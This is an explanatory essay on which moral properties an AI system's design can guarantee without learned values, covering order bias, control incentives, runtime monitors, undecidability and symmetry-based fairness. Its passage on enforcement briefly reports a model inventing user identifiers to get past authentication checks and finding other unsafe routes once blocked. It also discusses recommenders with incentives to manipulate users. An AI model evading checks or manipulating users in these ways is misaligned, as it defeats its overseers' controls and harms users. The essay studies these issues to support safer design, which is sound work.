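# Which moral properties an AI's architecture can guarantee without learned values

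## What it means for an architecture to guarantee a moral property

In AI safety, a structural guarantee is an assurance about a system's behaviour that follows from how engineers built or trained it, not from values it has learned. Most work on making AI behave well relies on learned values. Developers train a model on examples and human feedback until it tends to act as they want, then test how far that tendency holds. Researchers who take the structural approach look for moral properties, such as impartiality between people, that the design can guarantee.

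Two hypothetical hiring models each compare a pair of applicants and pick one. Developers trained the first to be fair by showing it many pairs in both orders and penalising it whenever its pick changed with the order. It may pass every test they run and still change its pick when a new pair is reversed. The second model scores each applicant separately with the same network and picks the higher score, so the order can affect its pick only if the scores are exactly tied. Its developers can know this from the architecture without testing the model.

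Order affects the output of ordinary language models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) traces the effect to the transformer, the network design behind most of them, which attaches a position code to each word and uses the codes to calculate how strongly words influence one another. Swapping two applicants changes these codes even though the words stay the same, so the output can change. *Maya a1* (2026) quotes a note in the code of Laya, a model that scores lists of options, in which its developers say that five identical options received raw scores that spread by 3.59. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, the usual conversion to probabilities makes the highest-scoring option about 36 times as likely as the lowest.

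A definition of order bias can also allow individual verdicts to depend on order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) requires that a model's performance, summed over a dataset, stay about the same when the items change places. A hiring model could meet this requirement while reversing many verdicts, as long as its mistakes in one order balance its mistakes in the other. An applicant presumably cares about their own verdict, and the separate scorer picks the same applicant from each pair in either order.

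An architecture that guarantees identical treatment of first and second place guarantees nothing beyond that. The model can still prefer women, or men, in both places, because gender reaches it through the text of the application. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews studies in which language models scored applicants differently by gender, mostly in women's favour. In one of these studies, the gap barely changed when the researchers altered the résumés' content.

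### Architecture and learned values

In the broad sense used here, architecture includes the network's structure, the training objective, the ordinary code around the network, and the data the system can access. A learned value is a disposition that training produces by adjusting the network's numerical weights, such as a preference for honest answers learned from thousands of rated examples.

Surrounding code belongs on the list because it can secure a property that the network lacks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* offers two remedies for order bias. One trains the network a little more, which reduces the bias. The other uses surrounding code to ask the question in several orders and combine the answers by voting, which removes the bias by construction. Voting takes extra computation, and the paper recommends it where strict consistency matters most.

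The training objective is harder to classify than the other items on the list. An objective that rewards fairness teaches a value, and testing has to establish whether the system learned it. But an objective can also secure a property by leaving something out. If no reward depends on what happens after the present step, training never rewards the system for giving up a present benefit for a future one. Arguments of this second kind count as structural because their premises are facts about the design, not about what the network learned.

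### States, actions, rewards and traces

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must carry a package across a river by a narrow bridge. People wander about, and if the robot collides with someone on the bridge, that person may fall in and drown.

In an even simpler version of the example, the bridge is three cells long, and the robot starts on the north bank. A person stands on the middle cell and will walk off after three turns. A collision always knocks the person into the water and never slows the robot.

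A *state* fully describes one moment by giving the robot's position, the person's position and the turn number. The available *actions* are to step forward or to wait. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for every state and action. Here they are all 0 or 1, but they could fall in between if the bridge were slippery. The *reward* is 1 for reaching the south bank, minus 0.01 for every turn taken. Together these make a Markov decision process (MDP), where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

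A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed. "Always step" is a policy, and so is "wait while someone stands on the next cell". A *trace* is the record of one complete run. Under the waiting policy, the trace is step, wait, wait, step, step, step, and the reward is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. "Always step" knocks the person off the bridge into the river, but it arrives in four turns and earns 0.96, so it is the best policy by this reward.

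### Control incentives

Whether an agent gains by influencing some part of the world depends on causal relationships, which researchers draw as a *causal influence diagram*. This is a graph whose arrows never form a loop, with nodes for the agent's decisions, its rewards (called utilities), and other relevant variables. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before choosing, and all other arrows show direct causal influence.

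Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define when an agent has a use for influencing a variable X. Suppose the agent follows its best policy. Now imagine that X alone behaves as if the agent had made some other decision d, while everything else runs as before. Write U for the agent's total reward, U(X_d) for its reward in the imagined case, and o for what it has observed. The agent has a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy and some decision d,

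E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

The full name is "instrumental control incentive"; an earlier preprint, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), used the short one.

Designers seldom have the numbers needed to check the inequality, but the diagram alone can show whether a control incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive over X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the reward, so the imagined change leaves the reward the same. The proof also shows that any diagram with such a path is compatible with some set of numbers that produces the incentive.

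"Admits" therefore means only that the incentive is possible. Even with a path from the choice of post to readers' opinions, the choice would give no control over those opinions if every post on the website shifted them by the same amount.

Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. This creates a path from posts to reward through opinion, so the system may gain by making users more predictable. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system has no control incentive over them because no decision can change them. (The 2020 preprint had criticized an earlier definition for counting influence that an agent could never exert.) Everitt and colleagues then change the reward so that the system earns it for clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions.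 This removes the path through influenced opinion, but the system still has reason to offer posts that suit the user.

In the bridge example, the robot knocks the person into the river even though it has no control incentive over them. Suppose the robot makes one decision, whether to step or wait when the person is on the next cell, and then always moves straight ahead. The decision affects the reward through the robot's position. It also affects the person's position, but the reward doesn't depend on that, so no path from the decision to the reward runs through the person and there is no control incentive. Everitt and colleagues explicitly state that their definition ignores side effects. Removing a control incentive therefore prevents harm only as a means to reward, and some other remedy is needed for harm that is a by-product.

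The method also requires the causal relations to be known. This is easier in cases like the recommender, where the designers choose the inputs to the reward. The method also cannot compare the strength of two incentives.

### Three strengths of guarantee

Structural guarantees differ in how much has to go right before they hold.

A *guarantee for all weights* holds whatever weights training produces. The separate scorer has such a guarantee. So does *Set-LLM* (2025), a language model whose architecture ignores the order of items in a set, reportedly without losing accuracy or running slower. This property is a case of what mathematicians call equivariance. It comes from the network's wiring, so it is there before training begins and remains even if training goes badly. The guarantee then depends only on the code implementing the design correctly.

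A *guarantee given a model* holds for any policy, provided the designer's model of the environment is correct. For example, the bridge robot could have a shield, a component that blocks any step onto an occupied cell. With the shield, the robot will not knock anyone into the river, however badly it has learned, as long as its sensors detect people and people stay where the model expects them. The guarantee does not cover someone who darts onto the next cell as the robot moves.

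*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) attaches the same condition to its own system, which checks candidate actions against a ranked list of ethical properties. The system chooses setting out the facts over pressing a user with misleading emotional appeals, but only if another component has already labelled the appeals as manipulation. If the label is wrong, the decision can be bad even when the reasoning is formally correct. Somebody also has to specify what counts as harm, and the proof does not check that specification.

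A *guarantee at the optimum* holds only if training finds the policy that is best by its objective. The redesigned recommender has a guarantee of this kind. Its new reward gives no credit for changing opinions, whatever policy the system follows, but the system's conduct will reflect this only if training has fitted it to the reward. A recommender that learned to provoke its users under the old reward, and then had too little training under the new one, could go on provoking them even though this no longer earned it any reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) notes that even an agent trained to the optimum of such an altered objective may still systematically affect the thing it has no incentive to control.

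The first kind of guarantee on this scale requires almost no assumptions about anything outside the program, the second requires some assumption about the world, and the third usually requires assumptions about both the world and training. Symmetry, myopic training, shields, limits on expected harm and the various barriers to manipulation all fall somewhere on the scale.

A single system can have guarantees of different strength. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this imagined cohort, race influences which school a student attends and the school influences the grade, while gender has no effect on grades. An accurate predictor will use the school, so race will affect its predictions. Everitt and colleagues propose withholding the school. If the causal diagram is right, there is then no path from race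 to the prediction, so race cannot affect it, however the predictor was trained. This is a guarantee given a model, though withholding the school makes the predictions less accurate. Gender is still an input. Using it would not improve accuracy, but whether the predictor ignores it depends on training, and even a perfectly accurate predictor might use gender to break a tie.

### Conduct and motive

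James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) restates for general readers a classification the philosopher published in 2006. An *ethical impact agent* merely has effects that matter morally, as a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right sum and an aircraft system that warns when the ground is near. An *explicit ethical agent* can process ethical information about many situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent*, such as an ordinary adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

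Structural guarantees produce implicit ethical agents, and Moor thought that aiming only for those was "to be content with too little".

*On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) defines an agent as fulfilling an expectation implicitly if it lacks the ability to violate it. An agent counts as explicit only if some theory of ethical action predicts its behaviour better than any known rival and nobody can guarantee that it will always act as that theory recommends. An agent that is guaranteed to follow the theory therefore cannot be explicit. This is partly stipulation, and it seems odd that a machine that weighed principles against each other and provably never went wrong would count as merely implicit.

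Still, the stipulation reflects a real difficulty. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues point out that the most important norms are vague and depend on context. A self-driving car should sometimes break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident, and a design that makes breaking the rule impossible would prevent this. Designers don't have to choose one approach for the whole system, since Moor allows one machine to be of several kinds at once. A car could use judgement about lanes and speed while a fixed mechanism keeps its doors shut when it is moving.

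*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) identifies two meanings of "ethical" in Moor's scheme. A machine may be ethical because its behaviour is acceptable, or because it can reason about ethics. A structural guarantee is meant to ensure acceptable behaviour.

Immanuel Kant draws this contrast in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), where he describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same, so that even a child pays no more than an experienced buyer. The customers get honest service, but the shopkeeper provides it because a good reputation is profitable. His conduct accords with duty without being done from duty, so for Kant it has no moral worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* explains that the link between such a motive and the right action is accidental, since the shopkeeper would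 have cheated if honesty had stopped being profitable.

That last point matters to an engineer too, because a system that behaves well only when that is to its advantage is unreliable. Kant's answer is a better motive. A structural answer would be a till that cannot ring up two prices for the same goods, so the child pays the same price as everyone else even when overcharging would be profitable. The till earns no moral credit. On the Kantian view in the Stanford Encyclopedia, present AI systems earn none either, because they have no duties, and responsibility stays with the people who design and use them. An architecture's guarantees concern conduct, and the till's guarantee covers only the price the child is charged.

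## Which forms of moral rule a mechanism can enforce

Whether a mechanism can enforce a moral rule depends partly on the rule's logical form. Much of the relevant theory comes from computer security research.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asks which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and halts it just before a violation. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has access only to the steps already taken and the one about to happen. Schneider excludes tools, such as theorem provers, that analyse a program's code to find out what it might do.

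### Schneider's theorem

The monitor observes only one run, so it can enforce a rule only if each run can be judged acceptable or unacceptable without information about other runs.

The monitor also has no information about the future. Suppose a run is unacceptable so far, but one more action would make it acceptable. The program might crash before taking that action, leaving the run unacceptable, so the monitor has to prevent the unacceptable beginning. It can do this without stopping acceptable runs only if no acceptable run starts with an unacceptable beginning.

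Finally, the monitor has to intervene at some definite step, so every unacceptable run must have become unacceptable after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. Write G for the set of acceptable traces, σ for a trace, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and σ[..i]τ for those steps followed by a continuation τ. G is a safety property if, for every trace σ,

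σ ∉ G ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ G.

A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a single run, and whose only power is to halt it, can enforce only safety properties.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, state the condition for every finite trace σ:

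∃τ: στ ∈ G.

However badly a run has gone so far, some continuation would satisfy the rule, so no finite record can show a breach.

### Three duties in a clinic

Schneider's examples come from computing, but the definitions can also cover moral rules. For example, an AI assistant in a clinic might have three duties: never disclose a patient's record, eventually help whoever asks, and help within ten minutes.

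"Never disclose a patient's record" is a safety property. Disclosure happens at a definite step, and nothing the assistant does later makes the record private again. A monitor can halt the assistant just before it sends the record.

"Eventually help whoever asks" is a liveness property. A patient who has waited a year may still get help tomorrow, so the record to date can never show that the rule has been broken. Halting the assistant would not enforce the rule, because it would prevent the help from ever coming.

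"Help within ten minutes" is again a safety property, because once ten minutes have passed without help, nothing can undo the violation. But halting can't enforce it. Schneider discusses a similar rule, that nobody should wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, and points out that time keeps passing after a monitor stops the program. If the monitor halts the assistant at minute nine, the patient still has no help at minute ten. The theorem limits halting to enforcing safety properties, but halting cannot enforce all of them. It fails here because the rule requires an act.

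Schneider notes that halting would work if the limit were a number of program steps, since a halted program takes no more steps. Such a limit would be worthless to the clinic, because an assistant that froze after nine steps would comply with a ten-step rule but leave the patient without help.

Prohibitions are easy to combine. Several halting monitors can run side by side and enforce all their rules at once, and making a monitor stricter never breaks a safety property. In the extreme case, a monitor that halts the assistant before it does anything enforces every prohibition but makes the assistant useless.

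The monitor must also detect the forbidden act. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the rule's author must identify them all. The clinic's assistant could reveal a diagnosis in an email, in a chat reply or through the department name on an appointment card.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents that send email and move money. A program can check exactly whether a transfer exceeds a daily cap. The rule "never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" is also a safety property, but a fallible classifier has to judge whether a text contains personal information. The designer then has to trade missed violations against false alarms, and sometimes the only gate that meets the required limit on misses is one that blocks everything. Blocking can also change what an agent tries next. The survey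 *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model that invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after the direct ones were closed.

### Monitors that can do more than halt

Ligatti and colleagues consider a monitor, which they call an *edit automaton*, that can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. They require that its output always obey the rule and that it leave runs that already obey the rule unchanged. The second requirement excludes monitors that meet the first by blocking everything.

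An edit automaton can hold back a doubtful action, let the program continue as if the action had happened, and release it once the sequence proves legitimate. For example, the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation isn't a safety property, because a missing confirmation could always arrive later. An edit automaton can still enforce the rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives.

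This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. Under such a rule, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it complies at infinitely many points along the way. They prove that edit automata can enforce any renewal property, provided that doing nothing complies and a program can decide whether any given finite run complies. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as a rule that a program must eventually carry out an audit.

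The clinic's duty to help eventually is not among them. Suppose a second patient asks before the first gets help, a third asks before the second gets help, and so on for ever. Everybody gets help, so the run is acceptable, but after the first request somebody is always waiting, so the run complies at only finitely many points. (Ligatti and colleagues give the same pattern for programs that open and close files or other resources.) Even with one patient at a time, holding actions back would not make the duty enforceable. The monitor can enforce the payment rule by delaying the payment that creates the duty, but the clinic's duty arises from a patient's request, which has already happened.

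Inserting actions is more useful here. A monitor with a clock could page a nurse at minute nine if the assistant had done nothing. This would enforce the ten-minute rule, as long as paging a nurse counts as help and the pager works. But somebody has to program the helpful act into the monitor beforehand. If help means sound medical advice, the monitor needs the same skill the clinic wanted from the assistant, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that skill.

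Suppressing actions also has limits. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Ray proves a related result for gates that must immediately allow or block each irreversible action. Such a gate cannot enforce the payment rule, because it cannot recall a payment it has allowed, and blocking it would obstruct customers who were about to confirm.

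*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) returns to monitors that can only halt a system. It distinguishes *controllable* actions, which the monitor can prevent, from *only observable* ones, such as clock ticks, which it can detect but not prevent. One of the paper's example rules forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can enforce this rule without controlling the failure or the clock, because it controls the logins.

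Another of their rules requires delivery within three time units of a request. If three ticks pass after a request without delivery, the rule is not yet broken, so the monitor must let the run continue. A fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent ticks. Basin and colleagues therefore tighten the definition of safety. Every trace that breaks the rule must have a beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, and that beginning must not end in an action the monitor can observe but not prevent. They prove that halting can enforce a rule exactly when the rule meets this condition, inaction complies with the rule, and a program can decide which finite traces still have an acceptable continuation.

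The distinction affects how a designer should word a moral rule. For the robot on the bridge, the monitor can enforce "never step onto an occupied cell" because it controls the robot's steps, but it cannot enforce "never share a cell with a person" because a person can walk into the robot's cell.

### Rules that compare runs

Some rules apply to all of a system's possible runs taken together. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) model a system as the set T of the traces of all its possible runs. An ordinary rule is a set P of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A *hyperproperty* is a set H of acceptable sets of traces, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. A limit on the average waiting time within each run is an ordinary rule, but a limit on the average over all possible runs is a hyperproperty, because quick runs can make up for slow ones.

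Their main example is *noninterference*, the rule that secret inputs make no difference to visible outputs. For a program P that takes a secret input h and a public input l and returns a visible result, it requires

P(h₁, l) = P(h₂, l) for all h₁, h₂ and l.

If a program prints 7 when the secret is 7, it may be leaking the secret, or it may print 7 every time. That run is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires another run with a different secret.

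Impartiality has the same form. In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Teuber and Beckert (2023) replace the secret with a protected attribute such as gender or age. If g is the attribute and u is everything else in the application, impartiality requires P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u) for any two values g₁ and g₂. Likewise, the hiring model that should ignore the order of two applicants must pick the same person when only their order changes.

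In one of Teuber and Beckert's examples, a bank lends to applicants with a credit score of at least 6, but requires at least 8 from those aged 60 or over. A 63-year-old with a score of 7 is refused. An auditor cannot tell from the record of that decision whether age mattered, because a bank that required an 8 from everyone would produce the same record. Teuber and Beckert think the stricter threshold may be justified, because the borrower needs to repay before retiring. Their method lets designers state such exceptions explicitly, so that auditors can dispute them.

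Even many records may not show whether a program's decisions depend on an applicant's group. Suppose the group g and another input u each take the value 1 or 2, independently and equally often, and a program approves an application when the two match. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, yet changing an applicant's group reverses every decision. Analyzing the code can detect this dependence. Teuber and Beckert used a theorem prover to show that a loan program that decides on credit score alone satisfies noninterference. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) reviews methods that check such rules automatically for any system with finitely many states.

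A designer who has only a monitor can enforce a stricter rule about single runs, such as "never read the applicant's age". If the program never reads the age, the age itself cannot affect the result. But the rule also forbids harmless uses, such as printing the age on a letter, and it does not cover other information that reveals age, such as the year an applicant left school.

Another option is to run several copies of the program at once and compare them. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) built an enforcer that corrects the outputs of a fixed number of parallel runs. They also proved that the general problem is undecidable when runs come one after another without limit, so no algorithm can solve every case.

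They also warn that halting a program can itself leak information, because an observer may learn something from the fact that it stopped. Halting can likewise break a rule of equal treatment, even though extra caution never breaks a prohibition. If a monitor cuts off one applicant's interview but lets an otherwise identical applicant of another gender continue, it treats them differently.

### What undecidability rules out

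No general test can determine, before a program runs, whether it will behave morally. This follows from *Rice's theorem* (1953), which applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

No test can tell, for every program, whether it would ever disclose a patient's record. Suppose such a test existed. For any program B and input y, we could write a new program that runs B on y and then discloses a record. The new program would disclose the record exactly when B stops, so we could use the test to determine whether B stops on y. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program.

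Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's input and output. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that an algorithm can easily check a structural property, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a test for traits such as being moral is possible. If being moral depends on motive, as in Kant's shopkeeper example, one program could be moral and another not even though their outputs are identical, and the theorem would not apply.

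*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) bases a moral dilemma on an undecidable problem. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software to control a railway switch. The software may contain a hidden instruction that would send a trolley onto a track where people are working. A robot has the complete source code and must release the engineer if the software is sound and detain her if it is malicious. The code determines which action is right, but no algorithm can find the answer in every such case.

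They prove this even for software that always finishes quickly. Given any program B and input y, they construct switch software that reads an input of length n and simulates the first n steps of B on y. If B stops within those steps, the software carries out the malicious instruction. Otherwise, it ends harmlessly. The switch software's running time grows in proportion to n. Some input triggers the malicious instruction if and only if B eventually stops on y, so a robot that always judged such software correctly would solve the halting problem.

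The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the story suggests. It shows that every robot fails on some software, which may differ from robot to robot. No single piece of software makes every robot fail, because for any given piece, either a robot that always releases the engineer or one that always detains her gives the right answer. Englert and colleagues say the hard cases may be rare and contrived.

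The proof also needs inputs of unlimited length. A real switch has limited memory and receives limited signals, so a robot could in principle check every case, though there may be far too many to check in practice.

The robot can protect the workers without predicting what the software will do. "Never send a trolley onto a closed track" is a safety property, and a device on the switch could block the command no matter which software issued it. The robot might still wrongly detain or release the engineer, but the workers would be safe.

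The robot could also require the engineer to supply a proof that the software is sound, which it could check mechanically even though the proof may be hard to find. The robot would then reject sound software that came without a proof, which in the story means detaining an innocent person, so the theorem still holds. But an honest engineer could avoid detention by writing software that she can prove correct. Englert and colleagues recommend that the law require producers of intelligent machines to supply computer-checkable proofs.

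*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no algorithm can test arbitrary AI systems for alignment, but that developers can build systems with a proven property out of parts and operations that preserve it. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a simple way to do this. A judge function checks each output of a model, and if it rejects one, the system returns a substitute that the judge is known to accept. As long as the model always finishes its computation, every output the system returns passes the judge, whatever the model has learned.

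The construction requires an acceptable substitute for every input. A refusal may be enough when the rule prohibits something, but not when it requires action, such as helping a patient within ten minutes. Someone also has to write the judge function, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty in practice. A guarantee about each output doesn't automatically extend to an agent that runs the model in a loop, because a series of individually acceptable steps may cause harm. They propose limiting the number of steps, which makes the agent's conduct checkable in principle but doesn't ensure that it is good.

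Gumbau Mezquita objects that a proof about a system today cannot establish what it will do after it rewrites itself, and shows that no algorithm can decide this for every self-modifying system. The designer can respond by letting the system adopt only changes proven to preserve the property. This excludes some harmless improvements, and Gumbau Mezquita considers such restrictions a real sacrifice of generality.

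Rice's theorem also rules out an algorithm that can decide, for any hiring program, whether it ignores the order of the applicants. The developers of the model that scores each applicant separately don't need such an algorithm, because they chose a design that ignores order.

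## Impartiality through symmetry

A model that scores each applicant separately satisfies the *anonymity* axiom from social choice theory, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences or interests into one decision. The axiom requires that swapping people's names never changes the decision. Majority voting satisfies it because the result depends only on how many votes each side received.

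Write x for a list of people's data, f for the decision rule, and σ for a permutation, which rearranges the list. If the verdict concerns something outside the list, such as whether a town should build a bridge, anonymity requires f(σx) = f(x), and mathematicians call f *invariant*. If the verdict concerns the people on the list, such as their chances of getting a job, it has to move with them:

f(σx) = σf(x).

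Under an *equivariant* rule, each applicant's chance doesn't depend on the order in which the applicants are listed. If the rule gives (Ana, Ben) chances of (0.8, 0.2), it must give (Ben, Ana) chances of (0.2, 0.8).

### Two ways to build symmetry in

The first way is *weight sharing*. Suppose one layer of a network receives a number for each of two applicants, x₁ and x₂, and returns

y₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ and y₂ = w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂.

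Swapping the inputs swaps the outputs for every input if and only if w₁₁ = w₂₂ and w₁₂ = w₂₁. The designer can therefore store two weights instead of four and use each twice, so the symmetry holds whatever values training gives them. The separate scorer is the special case in which w₁₂ is 0. If w₁₂ is not 0, an applicant's score depends on how strong the other applicant is, but still not on the order in which they are listed.

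The second way, *group averaging*, works on a finished model that lacks the symmetry. It runs the model on every order of the candidates and averages each candidate's scores. Suppose a model divides a total score of 1 between two candidates, giving the first-listed one 0.7 in the order (a, b) and 0.6 in the order (b, a). Candidate a then scores 0.7 and 0.4, and b scores 0.3 and 0.6. The averages are 0.55 for a and 0.45 for b, whichever order the user typed.

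In general, let G be a set of transformations that includes every combination of its members and the reverse of each. Mathematicians call such a set a group. The averaged model is

f_G(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹f(gx), summed over all g in G.

For each transformation g, the program applies g to the input, runs the model, and undoes g on the output. It then averages the results. If the input has already been transformed by some h, the program runs the model on the same inputs in a different order. The average is therefore transformed by h but otherwise unchanged, whatever the model has learned.

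A vote over the two orders would have tied, because the model picks whoever comes first each time. Averaging breaks the tie by counting how strongly the model favoured each candidate. Both methods need a run for every order, so a list of k items takes k! runs, which is 24 for four items and 120 for five. *Set-LLM* points out that rotating the list needs only k runs but no longer guarantees the same answer in every order.

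Averaging can also make the answers worse. *Equi-Tuning* (Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2022) proved that the averaged model is the equivariant model whose outputs stay closest to the original's. A follow-up, *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (Basu, Katdare and colleagues, 2023), found on a test called SCAN that staying close to the original doesn't guarantee good outputs. In SCAN, a network must translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. It sees "jump" only on its own during training, so it has to work out "jump twice" from commands such as "walk twice".

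An ordinary network scored 0% on the new commands. Averaging over a swap of "jump" and "run" raised this to only 7.1% and cut accuracy on familiar kinds of command from 99.1% to 62.5%. The network had learned to handle "run twice" well and "jump twice" badly, and averaging mixed the good output with the bad. The follow-up instead keeps only the output for the version of the command on which the network is most confident, then undoes any swap. This method scored 75.2% on the new commands and 98.4% on the familiar kinds. With some further training, plain averaging reached 97.9% on the new commands in the original *Equi-Tuning* experiments. The follow-up also proved that a weighted average stays equivariant even when a second network learns the weights.

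### Fairness within a team

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) used weight sharing to spread rewards across a team. In their simulated game, three pursuers chase one evader, which moves at speed 1.0 and steers away from them. The team earns 50 for a capture and loses 0.1 for each step without one. The pursuers' speed stands for their skill. A pursuer faster than 1.0 can catch the evader alone, while slower pursuers have to cooperate. Over 125,000 rounds of training, the pursuers' speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4.

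When each pursuer earned reward only for its own captures, the team's success fell quickly once its speed dropped to 1.0. When the pursuers shared the reward, they kept succeeding down to a speed of 0.5, but they divided the work unequally. Two herded the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. That agent acquired its role during training, since nothing in the design favoured it.

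Grupen and colleagues call a team fair if I(R; Z) = 0, where R records who earned the reward, Z is the agents' identities, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable helps predict another. In a fair team, knowing the agents' identities doesn't help an observer predict who will make the capture.

Their method, Fair-E (for "fairness through equivariance"), gives every pursuer the same weights. The proof that the team is then fair has three steps:

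1. Because the pursuers share weights, swapping two of them in the starting position swaps their actions.
2. Because they are physically alike, swapped positions and actions lead to swapped next positions, and so on to the end of the round. A round is therefore exactly as likely as its swapped twin.
3. Each pursuer therefore has the same chance of earning the reward.

The second step assumes that the agents are identical in everything that affects performance, such as top speed, and that their starting positions are exchangeable, so that no agent tends to start in a better place. The theorem would not apply if one pursuer had a slower motor or always started in a far corner. Weight sharing is a fact about the program, but it guarantees equal rewards only in a model where these assumptions hold. Even then, one pursuer still makes the capture in any given round. The agents' chances are equal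 across all possible rounds, so fairness here is a hyperproperty, meaning a property of the whole set of rounds.

Fair-E spread the captures much more evenly, but its success rate dropped steeply once the pursuers' speed fell below 0.9, far sooner than the unconstrained team's. A softer version, Fair-ER, has no theorem guaranteeing its fairness. It lets each agent keep its own weights and adds a training penalty, scaled by λ, that grows as the agent's heading differs more from its teammates'. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, the team maintained its success rate at speeds down to 0.7 but was slightly less fair. With λ at 1.0, it did worse than Fair-E. Across the settings tested, fairness reduced the success rate little or not at all down to a speed of 0.8, and steadily more below that.

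Grupen and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the loss of roles. Fair-E makes all the pursuers choose the same action in the same state, so none can herd while another waits. Equivariance doesn't strictly require identical actions. A team could follow the rule "whoever is nearest the evader goes for the capture and the others herd", and swapping two pursuers would just swap their roles. With exchangeable starting positions, each would be the catcher equally often. So some of the measured drop may come from requiring identical actions, and a design that let roles depend on position might avoid it.

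### Swapping demographic terms

Basu and colleagues applied group averaging to the words a language model uses for people. The designer lists pairs such as man/woman and king/queen, and every word not on the list counts as neutral. Let g be the operation that swaps each listed word for its partner. The model is fair in their sense if

P(gX₂ | gX₁) = P(X₂ | X₁)

for every prompt X₁ and continuation X₂. "The man worked as" and "the woman worked as" must then lead to "a nurse" with the same probability. To achieve this, the program runs the model on the prompt and on the swapped prompt, exchanges the probabilities of paired words in the second output, and averages the two.

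They tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, without any further training. For each demographic group and each of two tasks, the model wrote 500 continuations of prompts such as "The gay man was known for", and a classifier rated how favourably each text presented its subject. Averaging narrowed the gaps by gender, race and sexual orientation. They traced the small gap that remained to the classifier, which was learned and lacked the symmetry built into the averaged model. With the same random numbers, the averaged model wrote the same sentences about both groups, but the classifier gave a positive rating to a straight man "regarded as being a great champion of good morals" and not to a gay man described in the same words.

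Pronouns caused trouble because they don't pair one to one. "His" and "him" both correspond to "her", so the swap has no unique reverse. Basu and colleagues left such words off the list, but that makes them neutral, and a neutral word must be equally likely after "the man lost" and "the woman lost". The model then cannot use the noun to choose between "his" and "her", although it needs to link pronouns to the nouns they stand for (coreference) to write sensible English. Under the gender swap, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 23.85 to 24.82 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Basu and colleagues attribute the increase to the difficulty of sorting gendered words. The swaps for race and sexual orientation left perplexity almost unchanged.

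A relaxed version exempts "he", "she", "his", "her" and "him". It takes their probabilities straight from the original model, and perplexity returns to 23.86. But the exemption weakens the guarantee. Equality now holds only for other single words and no longer for whole sentences, since any sentence may contain an exempt pronoun.

### Removing the order of a list

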